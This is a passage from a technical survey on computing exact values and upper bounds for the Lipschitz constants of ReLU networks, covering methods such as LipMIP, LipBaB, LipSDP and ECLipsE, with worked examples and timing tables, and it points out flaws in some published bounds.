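Certificates are still possible despite the hardness theorems, because we can compute valid upper bounds, such as the product bound, in polynomial time. For networks with two or more hidden layers, however, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a bound within a fixed factor of the exact constant unless P = NP. Avoiding Lipschitz constants does not remove the difficulty, since deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is also NP-hard.

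The theorems concern the worst case, and their proofs use networks whose weights are chosen to encode hard problems. The constant may be easier to compute for trained networks. Jordan and Dimakis note that the solvers their exact algorithm uses usually run far faster than their worst case. But nobody has identified a natural property of trained networks that guarantees this speed. Sparse connections are not enough, because Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana's theorem holds even when each hidden ReLU has at most nine nonzero weights.

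For a local constant, the difficulty depends on how many ReLUs can switch between active and inactive inside the region. If none can, the network is linear there, and a single gradient norm gives the exact constant. If ten can, there are at most 1,024 activation patterns to check. A smaller ball usually contains fewer switches, but this depends on where it is. In a network with one hidden layer and no biases, every linear region touches the origin. Any ball around the origin, however small, therefore contains every gradient the network has, so computing its local constant is as hard as computing the global one.

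## Computing the exact constant of small networks

For a network with a few dozen hidden neurons, a computer can often find the exact constant in seconds or minutes, even though no fast method works for every network. The search must account for every activation pattern that occurs in the region, but it can rule out many in groups.

### The Jacobian as a mixed-integer program

A linear program maximizes a linear function under linear inequalities. A mixed-integer program also contains variables that must be 0 or 1. LipMIP, the algorithm of Jordan and Dimakis, formulates the computation of the local Lipschitz constant as a mixed-integer program and passes it to a standard solver. The input region must be bounded and have flat sides, like a box. In the basic version, the network must also have a single output, such as a score difference.

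1. Bound the input z of every ReLU over the region. If a layer's inputs lie within r of a centre c, entry by entry, then the values z lie within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. This gives numbers l and u with l ≤ z ≤ u.
2. If l is positive, the neuron is active throughout the region, and if u is negative, it is inactive. Give every other neuron a binary variable a, which is 1 when the neuron is active.
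3. Write the chain rule from the output back to the input, with the variables a as the slopes of the ReLUs.
4. Maximize the norm of the resulting gradient over all inputs in the region and all values of a that match them.

For one undecided neuron, the constraints that tie a to the input are

l(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ u · a.

With a = 1 they require z to lie between 0 and u, and with a = 0 between l and 0. (Jordan and Dimakis print a different pair of inequalities, which no z between −1 and 0 can satisfy. A program built from that pair could miss the steepest inputs and return too small a constant.)

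The program also has to multiply a by other variables. The neuron's output is a · z, and in the chain rule a multiplies v, the derivative of the network's output with respect to the neuron's output. Such products are not linear. But a is 0 or 1, and interval arithmetic gives limits p ≤ v ≤ q, so four linear inequalities define the product s = a · v exactly:

v − q(1 − a) ≤ s ≤ v − p(1 − a)

p · a ≤ s ≤ q · a

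If a = 1, the first line forces s to equal v. If a = 0, the second line forces s to be 0.

In the small network, take the ball of radius 4 around x = 3, which is the interval from −1 to 7. The two ReLU inputs, 2x and x − 1, range from −2 to 14 and from −2 to 6, so both neurons are undecided. The constraints are

−2(1 − a₁) ≤ 2x ≤ 14a₁ and −2(1 − a₂) ≤ x − 1 ≤ 6a₂,

and the slope of g is 2a₁ − a₂. The solver discards the choice a₁ = 0, a₂ = 1, the impossible combination that SeqLip had to allow, because no x satisfies both constraints. The largest slope that remains is 2, from a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.

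### Which norms stay linear

If input changes are measured in the maximum norm, the quantity to maximize is the 1-norm of the gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Since |v| = ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v), the program stays linear with one more binary variable per entry to encode its sign. If input changes are measured in the 1-norm, the quantity to maximize is the largest absolute value among the gradient's entries, which can be computed with the same operations because max(v, w) = v + ReLU(w − v). The Euclidean norm contains a sum of squares, which cannot be represented exactly with finitely many linear pieces.

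Sbihi, Jan and Couellan (2024), in *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem*, allow quadratic expressions instead. Their program keeps the products and, for the Euclidean norm, maximizes the squared length of the Jacobian times a vector y of length at most 1. It also covers the 1-norm and the maximum norm. Solvers for such programs exist, but the paper contains no numerical tests, so it is unknown how large a network the method can handle.

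### Wrong Jacobians at kinks

In an earlier example, automatic differentiation, the software routine that applies the chain rule, returned too large a slope because two ReLUs had a kink at the same input. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the returned slope is too small. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) also equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but at x = 0 the software sets both ReLU slopes to 0 and returns 0. No nearby input turns both neurons off, because the second is active when x < 0 and the first is active when x > 0.

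Dirksen and colleagues show that such errors occur only on a set of inputs with measure zero, so random sampling will almost never find one. An optimizer, however, searches for the inputs that maximize the objective, and these can be the ones where the errors occur. Mixed-integer programs can't use strict inequalities, so at z = 0 both values of the binary variable a satisfy the constraints. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), LipMIP can therefore set both variables to 1 at x = 0 and report a constant of 2, although the true constant is 1.

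Jordan and Dimakis rule this out with a condition called general position. In a network with d inputs, the points where any k neurons all have input zero must form a finite union of flat pieces of dimension d − k. With two inputs, this means each kink is a bent line, two kinks cross only at isolated points, and three never meet. With one input, no two neurons may have a kink at the same point. The small network satisfies this because its kinks are at 0 and 1.

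The condition works because it ensures that an input on exactly k kinks touches 2ᵏ linear regions, one for each way of switching those k neurons on or off. Whatever values the solver picks for a, one of these regions has the resulting Jacobian. Almost all weights satisfy the condition, but those of a network built from mirrored pairs of neurons, like the one above, do not.

Sbihi and colleagues show that without general position, the program still gives a valid Lipschitz bound, because the extra choices can only raise the maximum. They also consider keeping every ReLU input at least some distance m from zero, which excludes the kinks but makes the result a lower bound. For example, ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) has slope 1 between −1 and 1, but any m above 1 excludes that whole interval, and the program returns 0.

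The exact constant can also jump when the weights barely change. If we shift one bias to get ReLU(x) − ReLU(0.001 − x), the network is in general position, and both neurons are active between 0 and 0.001. The constant is now 2, although the function's output has changed by at most 0.001.

### Branch and bound over activation patterns

*LipBaB* (2021) searches the activation patterns directly. It keeps a list of subproblems, each with a part of the region and a record of which neurons are active, inactive or undecided there. To bound the constant on one part, it multiplies the layers, using the interval from 0 to 1 for each undecided slope. This gives an interval for every entry of the Jacobian. The algorithm takes the largest absolute value in each interval, and the norm of the resulting matrix is an upper bound.

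It then picks the subproblem with the highest bound and splits it at an undecided neuron in the earliest layer that has one. All earlier layers are linear on this part of the region, so the neuron's kink forms a flat cut through that part. A linear program checks which sides of the cut contain inputs and whether the cut also settles other neurons. For the small network, the search over all inputs runs as follows.

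| Part of the input space | Undecided neurons | Possible slopes of g | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All x | both | −1 to 2 | 2 |
| x below 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| x above 0 | the second | 1 to 2 | 2 |
| x between 0 and 1 | none | 2 | 2 |
| x above 1 | none | 1 | 1 |

The first cut, at x = 0, also determines the second neuron's state to the left of the cut, since x − 1 is negative there. The second cut leaves three linear regions. The region with the highest bound has no undecided neurons, so its bound is the exact constant, 2. At x = 3, this constant certifies a radius of 2.

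If every split leaves inputs on both sides, the algorithm solves at most 2k − 1 subproblems for a region with k linear pieces, or five here. Larger searches usually need far fewer than 2k − 1, because the algorithm never splits a part whose bound is below the final answer. It also works for any p-norm, since it only has to compute norms of known matrices.

The highest bound on the list is valid at every stage. On a network with ten inputs and three hidden layers of 30 neurons, over a cube of side 0.1, the first Euclidean bound was 139.8 after 0.2 seconds. It fell to 30.7 after 19 seconds, and the search reached the exact value, 19.5, after 79 seconds.

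*LipBaB* uses strict inequalities, so it considers only the interiors of linear regions and avoids the problem of coinciding kinks. However, the linear-programming solver has a tolerance of 10⁻⁷, so in rare cases it may accept a part that contains no inputs. The reported constant could then be larger than the exact one, though certificates based on it would still be valid.

### Other activations, and how far the search scales

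*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extends the algorithm to any continuous piecewise linear activation. The user supplies a list of flat-sided regions and the linear function that the activation computes on each, and the search creates one subproblem per region instead of always two. MaxMin, for example, sorts neurons' values in pairs, so it has one linear form when the first value is larger and another when the second is. Max pooling fits the same scheme. Before the search starts, the algorithm computes the Jacobian at some sampled inputs to get a lower bound, so a user who stops the search early has an interval that contains the constant.

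Splittgerber tested it on small networks that predict one or a few numbers from tabular data. The table gives global Euclidean constants and includes LipSDP, the semidefinite method, for comparison.

| Data and layer sizes | Activation | Product bound | LipSDP | Exact constant | Time for exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 9-16-16-1 | ReLU | 14.27 | 11.22 | 11.21 | 21 seconds |
| Abalone, 9-16-16-1 | MaxMin | 10.41 | 8.83 | 4.49 | 6 minutes |
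| Wine, 11-12-12-1 | ReLU | 5.86 | 1.84 | 1.74 | 37 seconds |
| Wine, 11-12-12-1 | MaxMin | 3.78 | 2.87 | 2.79 | 2 seconds |
| Wine, 11-24-24-1 | MaxMin | 6.10 | 4.70 | 4.23 | 6 minutes |
| Bike sharing, 13-20-16-8-3 | ReLU | 30,848 | 5,895 | 10,802 | 11 hours |
| Bike sharing, 13-20-16-8-3 | MaxMin | 13,145 | 9,946 | unfinished | over 24 hours |

Network size alone predicts the run time poorly. The ReLU network for wine took longer than the larger one for abalone, and Splittgerber suspects that more complex data leads to more linear regions in the input space. The computation for the wine ReLU network with 24 neurons per layer had not finished after 12 hours.

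Restricting the search to a smaller input region can make it much faster and give a smaller constant. For the MaxMin network with 24 neurons per layer, the search took 5 seconds and gave a constant of 3.32 when every input had to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. With limits of ±0.4, it took 136 seconds and gave 4.12. At ±1, the constant was already equal to the global one.

### What exact values are good for

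Exact constants can show that an estimator is wrong. In the bike-sharing row, LipSDP's 5,895 is little more than half the true constant, so it is not a valid upper bound. It comes from the "network" variant, which is the most accurate in theory. The same variant returned 1.30 for the smaller ReLU network on wine, where the true constant is 1.74, and the table shows another variant's result instead. Without the exact values, 1.30 would have looked like the better bound.

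Sampling can also greatly underestimate the constant. For the wider MaxMin network on the wine dataset, the largest slope at five million grid points was 1.63, but the true constant is 4.23.

Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to measure the average errors of other methods in the maximum norm on two sets of networks. Networks in the first set distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s and had three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the constant was computed over a ball of radius 0.1. Those in the second had ten inputs and slightly wider layers, and the constant was computed over the whole unit cube. LipMIP took an average of 69 seconds on the first set and 39 seconds on the second.

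| Method | Error on digits, small ball | Error on synthetic data, unit cube |
|---|---|---|
| Largest of 1,000 sampled gradients | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER, a statistical estimate from samples | −37% | +28% |
| LipMIP with a allowed to take fractions | +39% | +362% |
| Interval bounds on the Jacobian | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP, network variant | +114% | +39% |
| Product bound | +213% | +997% |

The ranking of the methods depends on the region. LipSDP and the product bound are global Euclidean constants converted to the maximum norm, so they do not get tighter on a small ball, while the interval methods lose accuracy as more neurons become undecided. CLEVER's error changes sign between the two experiments, so no fixed safety factor taken from one would correct it in the other.

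Exact values also let researchers study how training affects the constant without wondering whether a trend comes from the estimator. In one experiment on a network with two inputs, Jordan and Dimakis found that the constant grew during training. Penalizing the squares of the weights, a common way to keep a network smooth, led to a larger constant than using no penalty, while training on adversarial examples kept it lowest.

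For certifying a single input, it is usually better to have a mixed-integer solver minimize the score difference over a ball directly than compute an exact constant. That program is smaller because it encodes only the scores, not the chain rule. In the small network, it would prove the full radius of 3 at x = 3, where the constant proves only 2. The constant is more useful when one computation must cover many inputs. For the MaxMin network on abalone, a six-minute computation proves that no change of length 0.1 to any input, in the normalized units of the data, can move the prediction by more than 0.45, compared with a limit of 1.04 from the product bound.

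## LipSDP: a bound from the slopes of the activation functions

Exact search took 11 hours on a network with only 44 hidden neurons. LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids the search by giving up exactness. It uses only the slope restriction, which for a ReLU means that every chord has a slope between 0 and 1, and ignores which activation patterns occur. The best bound that follows from LipSDP's conditions is the solution of a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve to its global minimum.

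### From slopes to a quadratic inequality

A network with one hidden layer computes f(x) = W₂ · φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where φ applies the activation function to each entry. If two inputs differ by Δx, the inputs to the hidden neurons differ by Δz = W₁Δx, because the bias b₁ cancels. If the hidden neurons' outputs differ by Δh, the network's outputs differ by W₂Δh.

For neuron i, the slope restriction means that Δhᵢ = sᵢΔzᵢ for some sᵢ between 0 and 1. We don't know sᵢ, but we can eliminate it:

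Δhᵢ · (Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≥ 0.

The left side equals sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)Δzᵢ², which is never negative. For example, when x goes from 0 to 3 in the small network, the input of the second neuron goes from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2. So Δz is 3, Δh is 2, and the left side is 2 · (3 − 2) = 2. The inequality also implies the slope restriction, since it holds only if Δhᵢ lies between 0 and Δzᵢ. Control theorists call this an incremental quadratic constraint, because it is quadratic and applies to the differences between two evaluations of a function.

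If an activation has slopes between α and β, the constraint becomes (Δhᵢ − αΔzᵢ)(βΔzᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≥ 0. For example, the sigmoid has α = 0 and β = 1/4.

### The matrix condition

The goal is to prove that ‖W₂Δh‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖² for some number ρ, which makes √ρ a Lipschitz bound. Fazlyab and colleagues give each neuron a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 and add up the weighted constraints. Suppose that for all vectors Δx and Δh,

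ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖W₂Δh‖² ≥ 2λ₁Δh₁(Δz₁ − Δh₁) + … + 2λₙΔhₙ(Δzₙ − Δhₙ).

For every change the network can produce, each term on the right is at least zero, so the left side is too. This is the Lipschitz inequality we wanted.

The condition is easy to check because it covers all vectors, including pairs Δx and Δh that the network can't produce. If we move everything to the left and replace Δz with W₁Δx, we get a quadratic expression in the entries of Δx and Δh. Such an expression is never negative exactly when its matrix has no negative eigenvalues. With T as the diagonal matrix of the weights λᵢ, the matrix is

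[ρI, −W₁ᵀT; −TW₁, 2T − W₂ᵀW₂].

For slopes between α and β, the top left block gains the term 2αβW₁ᵀTW₁, and each off-diagonal block gains a factor of α + β.

The unknowns ρ and T enter this matrix linearly, so minimizing ρ is a semidefinite program. Any ρ and T that satisfy the condition give a valid bound, even if ρ is not the minimum.

### Worked examples

The absolute value |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has hidden weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1). The product bound is √2 · √2 = 2, but the true constant is 1. Write t for the change in the input, and a and b for the changes in the two hidden outputs. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 and ρ = 1, the quadratic expression is

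t² − (a + b)² − 2a(t − a) − 2b(−t − b) = (t − a + b)².

A square is never negative, so LipSDP proves the exact constant of 1.

For the score difference g of the small network, the hidden weights are (2, 1) and the output weights are (1, −1). The weights λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 2 with ρ = 4 give the matrix

[4, −2, −2; −2, 1, 1; −2, 1, 3],

whose quadratic expression is (2t − a − b)² + 2b². This is never negative either, so the Lipschitz constant is at most √4 = 2, and the certified radius at x = 3 is 4/2 = 2. No other weights give a smaller ρ. The slope restriction allows the first neuron to have slope 1 while the second has slope 0, which means a = 2t and b = 0. Every term on the right of the condition is then zero, and the left side is ρt² − 4t², so ρ must be at least 4.

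This result depends on applying LipSDP to the score difference. For the pair (A, B), both neurons can have slope 1 at once under the slope restriction, so the bound can't be below √5, and the radius theorem gives 1.26 again. In a ten-class network, the sharper certificate requires a separate program for each pair of classes, with W₂ replaced by the difference between the two classes' rows of the last weight matrix.

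LipSDP also handles the two misaligned layers for which no rescaling could lower the product bound of 10. In the matrix condition, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) separate. If both neurons have weight λ, the condition requires

ρ ≥ 100λ² / (2λ − 0.01) and ρ ≥ λ² / (2λ − 1).

In the relevant range, the first limit rises with λ and the second falls. They meet at λ = 0.505, where both equal 25.5025. The bound is the square root of this value, 5.05, which is the true Lipschitz constant of that ReLU network.

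### Why the bound can still be too large

*Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) notes that the matrix condition is sufficient but not necessary, so minimizing ρ does not generally give the exact constant. For example, the MAX-CUT network for a triangle has an exact constant of √2 ≈ 1.41. Equal weights are optimal because the three nodes play the same role. The best weight is 1.5, which gives ρ = 2.25 and a bound of √ρ = 1.5, 6 percent too high. The product bound is 3.

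The error in this network comes from merging the constraints into one weighted sum, not from impossible patterns, since the patterns that matter all occur. Δx and Δh can violate the slope restriction at one neuron and still make the sum positive if the other neurons' terms compensate, so ρ has to cover these changes too. Kuang and colleagues call this step the lossy S-procedure, after the control-theory name for proving one quadratic inequality from a weighted sum of others.

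### Many layers

With more hidden layers, every neuron contributes a constraint of the same form. The input change for layer k is WₖΔhₖ₋₁, where Δhₖ₋₁ is the output change of the previous layer and Δh₀ is Δx. If we add all the weighted constraints to the Lipschitz inequality, the matrix for two hidden layers is

[ρI, −W₁ᵀT₁, 0; −T₁W₁, 2T₁, −W₂ᵀT₂; 0, −T₂W₂, 2T₂ − W₃ᵀW₃].

Each further layer adds one row and one column of blocks to the matrix. Each constraint involves only two neighbouring layers, so the matrix is block-tridiagonal, with nonzero blocks only on the diagonal and directly beside it. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the matrix has 984 rows, and the program optimizes over 200 weights and ρ.

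The product bound corresponds to giving every neuron in a layer the same weight, which is the product of the squared spectral norms of the later weight matrices. Syed and Hu use an equivalent scaling. They call LipSDP the least conservative bound with a polynomial-time guarantee for activations with slopes between 0 and 1.

A derivation by Kuang and colleagues shows geometrically how LipSDP improves on the product bound. The product bound tracks only the greatest length of the possible changes after each layer, so it encloses them in a ball. Eliminating the layers from the LipSDP matrix one at a time gives an ellipsoid after each layer instead. An ellipsoid can be long in the directions that a layer stretches and short in the others, so the bound doesn't always multiply the longest axis by the next layer's norm.

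### One weight per neuron or one per layer

The version described so far is LipSDP-Neuron, which has a separate weight for every neuron. LipSDP-Layer uses the same weight for all the neurons in a layer. Its constraints therefore reduce to one per layer:

Δh · (Δz − Δh) ≥ 0.

This places Δh in the ball whose diameter is the segment from 0 to Δz. The separate constraints place Δh in a smaller set, the box with opposite corners at 0 and Δz.

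In the small network, a unit step in x gives Δz = (2, 1). LipSDP-Layer allows Δh to be anywhere in the disc centred at (1, 0.5) with radius √5/2. The largest change in g over this disc is

(1 − 0.5) + √2 · √5/2 ≈ 2.08,

which is slightly more than the 2 from LipSDP-Neuron. The product bound allows any Δh of length up to √5, in any direction, and so gives √2 · √5 ≈ 3.16.

Kuang and colleagues point out that the two variants respond differently to rescaling. If we rescale a ReLU by α, we can offset this in LipSDP-Neuron by dividing that neuron's weight λᵢ by α², but LipSDP-Layer has no separate weight for each neuron. Rescaling the first neuron of the small network by 100 raises LipSDP-Layer's bound from 2.08 to about 100.5, while LipSDP-Neuron's bound stays at 2.

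### The coupled variant and its error

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed a third variant, LipSDP-Network, as the most accurate. It adds a constraint for every pair of neurons i and j:

(Δhᵢ − Δhⱼ) · ((Δzᵢ − Δzⱼ) − (Δhᵢ − Δhⱼ)) ≥ 0.

The idea was that all the neurons share one activation function, so the slope restriction should also apply between neurons. Adding these constraints allows more choices of T, so the minimum ρ cannot rise.

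Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed that this constraint is false. Suppose that one ReLU's input goes from 0 to 1 and another's goes from −1 to 0. Both inputs rise by 1, so Δzᵢ − Δzⱼ = 0. The first output rises from 0 to 1 while the second stays at 0, so Δhᵢ − Δhⱼ = 1. The left side of the constraint is 1 · (0 − 1) = −1. (They print −1.5 as the second starting value, but their stated result requires −1. The constraint fails with either number.)

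The proof of a lemma in the 2019 paper contains an error: it treats the increments of different neurons as points on the same curve. The slope restriction applies only to two points on the same curve. At a single input, the points (zᵢ, hᵢ) and (zⱼ, hⱼ) both lie on the graph of the activation, so a constraint between them is valid. But the lemma is about increments, and the curve for a neuron's increments depends on where the neuron starts. If a ReLU's input increases by δ, its output increases by ReLU(δ) when the input starts at 0 and by ReLU(δ − 1) when it starts at −1. At δ = 1, these increases are 1 and 0.

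The resulting bound can be far too small. Pauli and colleagues give the example of the network tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5, which approximates a cosine between −π/2 and π/2 and has a Lipschitz constant of about 1. Any change in x changes both neurons' inputs by the same amount, so the coupling constraint wrongly implies that their outputs also change by the same amount and that the network's output never changes. The matrix condition then holds for every positive ρ, however small.

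LipSDP-Network fails on the small network too. Since Δz₁ − Δz₂ = Δx, the coupling constraint implies that g changes by between 0 and Δx, and the program returns a bound of 1. That bound gives the same false radius of 4 at x = 3 as sampling did.

| Method | Bound for g | Radius at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 3.16 | 1.26 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 2.08 | 1.92 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 2 | 2 |
| LipSDP-Network (unsound) | 1 | 4, but the true radius is 3 |

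Pauli and colleagues restore the theorem by requiring T to be diagonal, which leaves the Neuron and Layer variants valid. Later comparisons have still included the invalid Network variant, which is why Splittgerber's results contain a LipSDP value below the exact constant.

### Biases and states that never occur

The biases cancel in the first step of the derivation, so the matrix doesn't contain them. If we remove the bias of −1 from the small network, g becomes ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x). Both neurons now switch on at x = 0, so g has slope 0 below zero and slope 1 above, and its constant falls from 2 to 1. LipSDP still returns 2. The margin at x = 3 is now 3, so LipSDP certifies a radius of 1.5, while the exact constant would certify the full radius of 3.

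No other method that uses only the weights could give a tighter bound here, because any negative bias on the second neuron, even −0.001, creates a short interval where only the first neuron is active and g has slope 2.

The bound can become looser as the layer gets wider. For the earlier network of 100 ReLUs with alternating output weights, LipSDP returns 50 whatever the biases are. This is exact for one choice of biases, but for another the true constant is 0. Kuang and colleagues estimate that the bound for a ReLU or tanh layer of width d can be too large by a factor of order d for this reason, and that these factors can multiply with depth.

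LipSDP also can't account for dead neurons. In the earlier example with a product bound of 10⁶ and a true constant of 0, the slope restriction allows both ReLUs to have slope 1, so LipSDP can't return less than 10⁶ either. Proving that the constant is 0 requires information about which values the first ReLU can output, which constraints on increments don't provide.

Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler (2026) responded to this looseness in *Lipschitz Bounds for Neural Networks Using a Two-Copy Linear Fractional Transformation*. In control theory, a linear fractional transformation is a way of writing a system as a linear part connected in a loop to its nonlinear parts. According to Kuang and colleagues, the method places the semidefinite program inside an exponential-time algorithm. It therefore loses LipSDP's main advantage over exact search, which is polynomial running time.

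Another way to use the biases is to restrict the inputs to a region and find out which neurons can switch there. For x between 2 and 4, both ReLUs in the small network are always active, so their slopes are exactly 1 and the bound falls to 1. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2026) generalizes LipSDP to allow separate slope limits for each neuron.

### The 2019 experiments

Fazlyab and colleagues timed both valid variants on a nine-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, using networks with one hidden layer.

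| Hidden neurons | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 1,000 | 28 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 1,500 | 82 seconds | 59 seconds |
| 3,000 | 735 seconds | 473 seconds |

Doubling the width from 1,500 to 3,000 neurons made LipSDP-Neuron take nine times as long. At 3,000 neurons, LipSDP-Layer was only about a third faster, even though it has only one weight to optimize instead of 3,000. This is because its matrix is just as large, and the solver has to keep the whole matrix free of negative eigenvalues.

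For deep networks, Fazlyab et al. split the layers into groups of five, bounded each group separately and multiplied the results. Bounding a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons this way took about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and under 4 minutes with LipSDP-Layer. The product is a valid bound by the composition rule, but it can be loose wherever two groups meet, just as the product bound is between layers. If each of the 99 junctions in this network made the bound 10 percent looser, the final result would be about 12,500 times larger than without splitting.

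Fazlyab and colleagues tested the accuracy of their bounds on digit classifiers with five hidden layers. LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than SeqLip and than a method by Combettes and Pesquet whose running time grows exponentially with depth. Fazlyab and colleagues also compared their bounds with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they call the naive lower bound, and concluded that the true constants were very close to this lower bound.

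However, that quantity is not always a lower bound on the true constant. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, the product of the weight matrices is 2 but the constant is 1. The product is the slope the network would have if every neuron were active, and in some networks no input activates them all. It is still a lower limit on what LipSDP can return, because the slope restriction allows every slope to be 1. When the LipSDP-Neuron bound is close to this limit, no method based only on slopes between 0 and 1 can improve it much, but the true constant may be much smaller.

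A near match with the same quantity does not show that LipSDP-Network's bound is accurate, although Fazlyab and colleagues took it as a sign of accuracy. In the small network, the product of the weight matrices is 2 − 1 = 1, which equals LipSDP-Network's bound, but the true constant is 2.

In the experiments, networks trained to resist attacks had lower LipSDP bounds than ordinarily trained ones. LipSDP remains the reference method for semidefinite bounds, according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), but its matrix grows with the network's depth, and several newer methods solve or approximate the same program faster.

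## Making semidefinite and polynomial estimators scale

LipSDP is slow because its single matrix constraint covers the whole network. With n hidden layers of m neurons, the matrix has about nm rows and the program has about nm unknowns. Standard software uses an interior-point solver, which updates all the unknowns together at every step. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, put the total computation at order n⁴m⁴, so doubling either the depth or the width can multiply the time by 16. On their laptop, with 80 neurons per layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 44 seconds for 10 layers and 303 seconds for 20. With 30 layers, it exceeded the 15-minute limit.

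Memory is the other obstacle. The solver stores dense matrices with a row and a column for every unknown, so memory use grows with the square of the number of neurons. One such matrix for the 802,816 outputs of ResNet-18's first layer would take about 5 terabytes in double precision.

### Splitting the constraint into overlapping blocks

Because the LipSDP matrix is block-tridiagonal, most of its entries are zero. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, use this to replace the large constraint with many small ones. Their method rests on a theorem about matrices whose nonzero entries form overlapping blocks along the diagonal. Such a matrix has no negative eigenvalues exactly when it is a sum of matrices that each fit inside one block and have no negative eigenvalues themselves. For example,

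[1, −1, 0; −1, 2, −1; 0, −1, 1]

is the sum of two copies of [1, −1; −1, 1], one in the upper left corner and one in the lower right. The blocks overlap in the middle entry, and the 2 there splits into 1 + 1. In a larger problem, the solver has to find the right split of every shared entry, which adds unknowns.

For a network with 50 layers of 50 neurons, Chordal-LipSDP replaces one matrix of 2,452 rows with 49 blocks of at most 100 rows each. Its optimum is identical to LipSDP's, so it loses no accuracy. In tests on 50 random networks, it was much faster than LipSDP beyond about 20 layers. At 10 layers or fewer it was sometimes slower, probably because of the extra constraints linking the blocks. It also needs more memory than LipSDP, and some runs on the largest network crashed on a machine with 125 gigabytes of RAM.

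Xue and colleagues also report bounds that improve by at least an order of magnitude when each neuron is coupled with several others. These bounds are not valid certificates, because they use the false constraint from LipSDP-Network. In a footnote added after publication, Xue and colleagues acknowledge that only the version without coupling is valid.

### The ECLipsE recursion

Xu and Sivaranjani go further and eliminate the layers one at a time. Dividing the LipSDP matrix by ρ turns its first block into the identity, and the diagonal weight matrices T₁, T₂ and so on absorb the change of scale. The calculation then runs from input to output.

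1. Start with M₀ = I.
2. At hidden layer k, choose positive weights Tₖ and compute Mₖ = 2Tₖ − TₖWₖMₖ₋₁⁻¹WₖᵀTₖ. This is the block that remains after Gaussian elimination removes the earlier layers.
3. Check that Mₖ has only positive eigenvalues, and go on to the next layer.
4. After the last hidden layer, let M be the final matrix and W the output weights. The Lipschitz bound is the square root of the spectral norm of WM⁻¹Wᵀ.

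These matrices describe the ellipsoids that LipSDP uses in place of the product bound's balls. If the input changes by Δx, the output of layer k changes by some Δh with

Δhᵀ Mₖ Δh ≤ ‖Δx‖².

The elimination would give the same bound as LipSDP-Neuron if the best weights for all layers were chosen together. Any loss comes from choosing each Tₖ without accounting for the later layers. ECLipsE accounts for the next layer by choosing Tₖ to minimize the largest change that can reach that layer's activations, which is a semidefinite program only as large as one layer. With a single hidden layer, accounting for the next layer covers the whole network, so ECLipsE finds LipSDP's bound of 2 for the score difference g of the small network.

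ECLipsE-Fast doesn't look ahead at all. It computes σ, the spectral norm of WₖMₖ₋₁⁻¹Wₖᵀ, and gives every neuron in the layer the weight 1/σ. For g, the hidden weights are (2, 1), so σ = 5 and every weight is 1/5. The recursion then gives

M₁ = [0.24, −0.08; −0.08, 0.36] and M₁⁻¹ = [4.5, 1; 1, 3].

With the output weights (1, −1), the bound is √(4.5 − 1 − 1 + 3) = √5.5 ≈ 2.35. At x = 3, this certifies a radius of 1.71, compared with 1.26 from the product bound.

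All of this improvement comes from keeping the ellipsoid. The eigenvalues of M₁ are 0.2 and 0.4, and if we replaced M₁ with 0.2 · I, a ball that contains the ellipsoid, the bound would be √10 ≈ 3.16, which is the product bound again. (Xu and Sivaranjani's proof states that Mₖ equals I/σ, but this must be a slip, since by their own formula Mₖ is at least I/σ.)

The total computation falls to order nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* points out that memory doesn't grow with depth, because the recursion needs only a few matrices at a time. The table gives times in seconds for random ReLU networks with 80 neurons per layer.

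| Layers | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE | LipSDP-Layer | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 | 12 | 18 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 303 | 28 | 125 | 0.05 |
| 30 | over 900 | 43 | 393 | 0.06 |
| 50 | over 900 | 82 | over 900 | 0.09 |
| 100 | not run | 157 | not run | 0.14 |

The ECLipsE methods lose little accuracy compared with LipSDP. With 20 layers, ECLipsE's bound was 76.52 percent of the product bound, and LipSDP-Neuron's was 76.48 percent. ECLipsE-Fast's was 88.1 percent, compared with 87.8 percent for LipSDP-Layer. But there is little to gain over the product bound on such networks. Even with 100 layers, ECLipsE's bound was still 56 percent of the product bound.

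In these tests, Combettes and Pesquet's exponential-time method returned values only 55 to 64 percent as large as LipSDP-Neuron's, even though Fazlyab and colleagues had found LipSDP-Neuron to be the tighter of the two. The tests include no exact constants, so it is unclear whether LipSDP's values are nearly double the true constants or the other method's values are too small.

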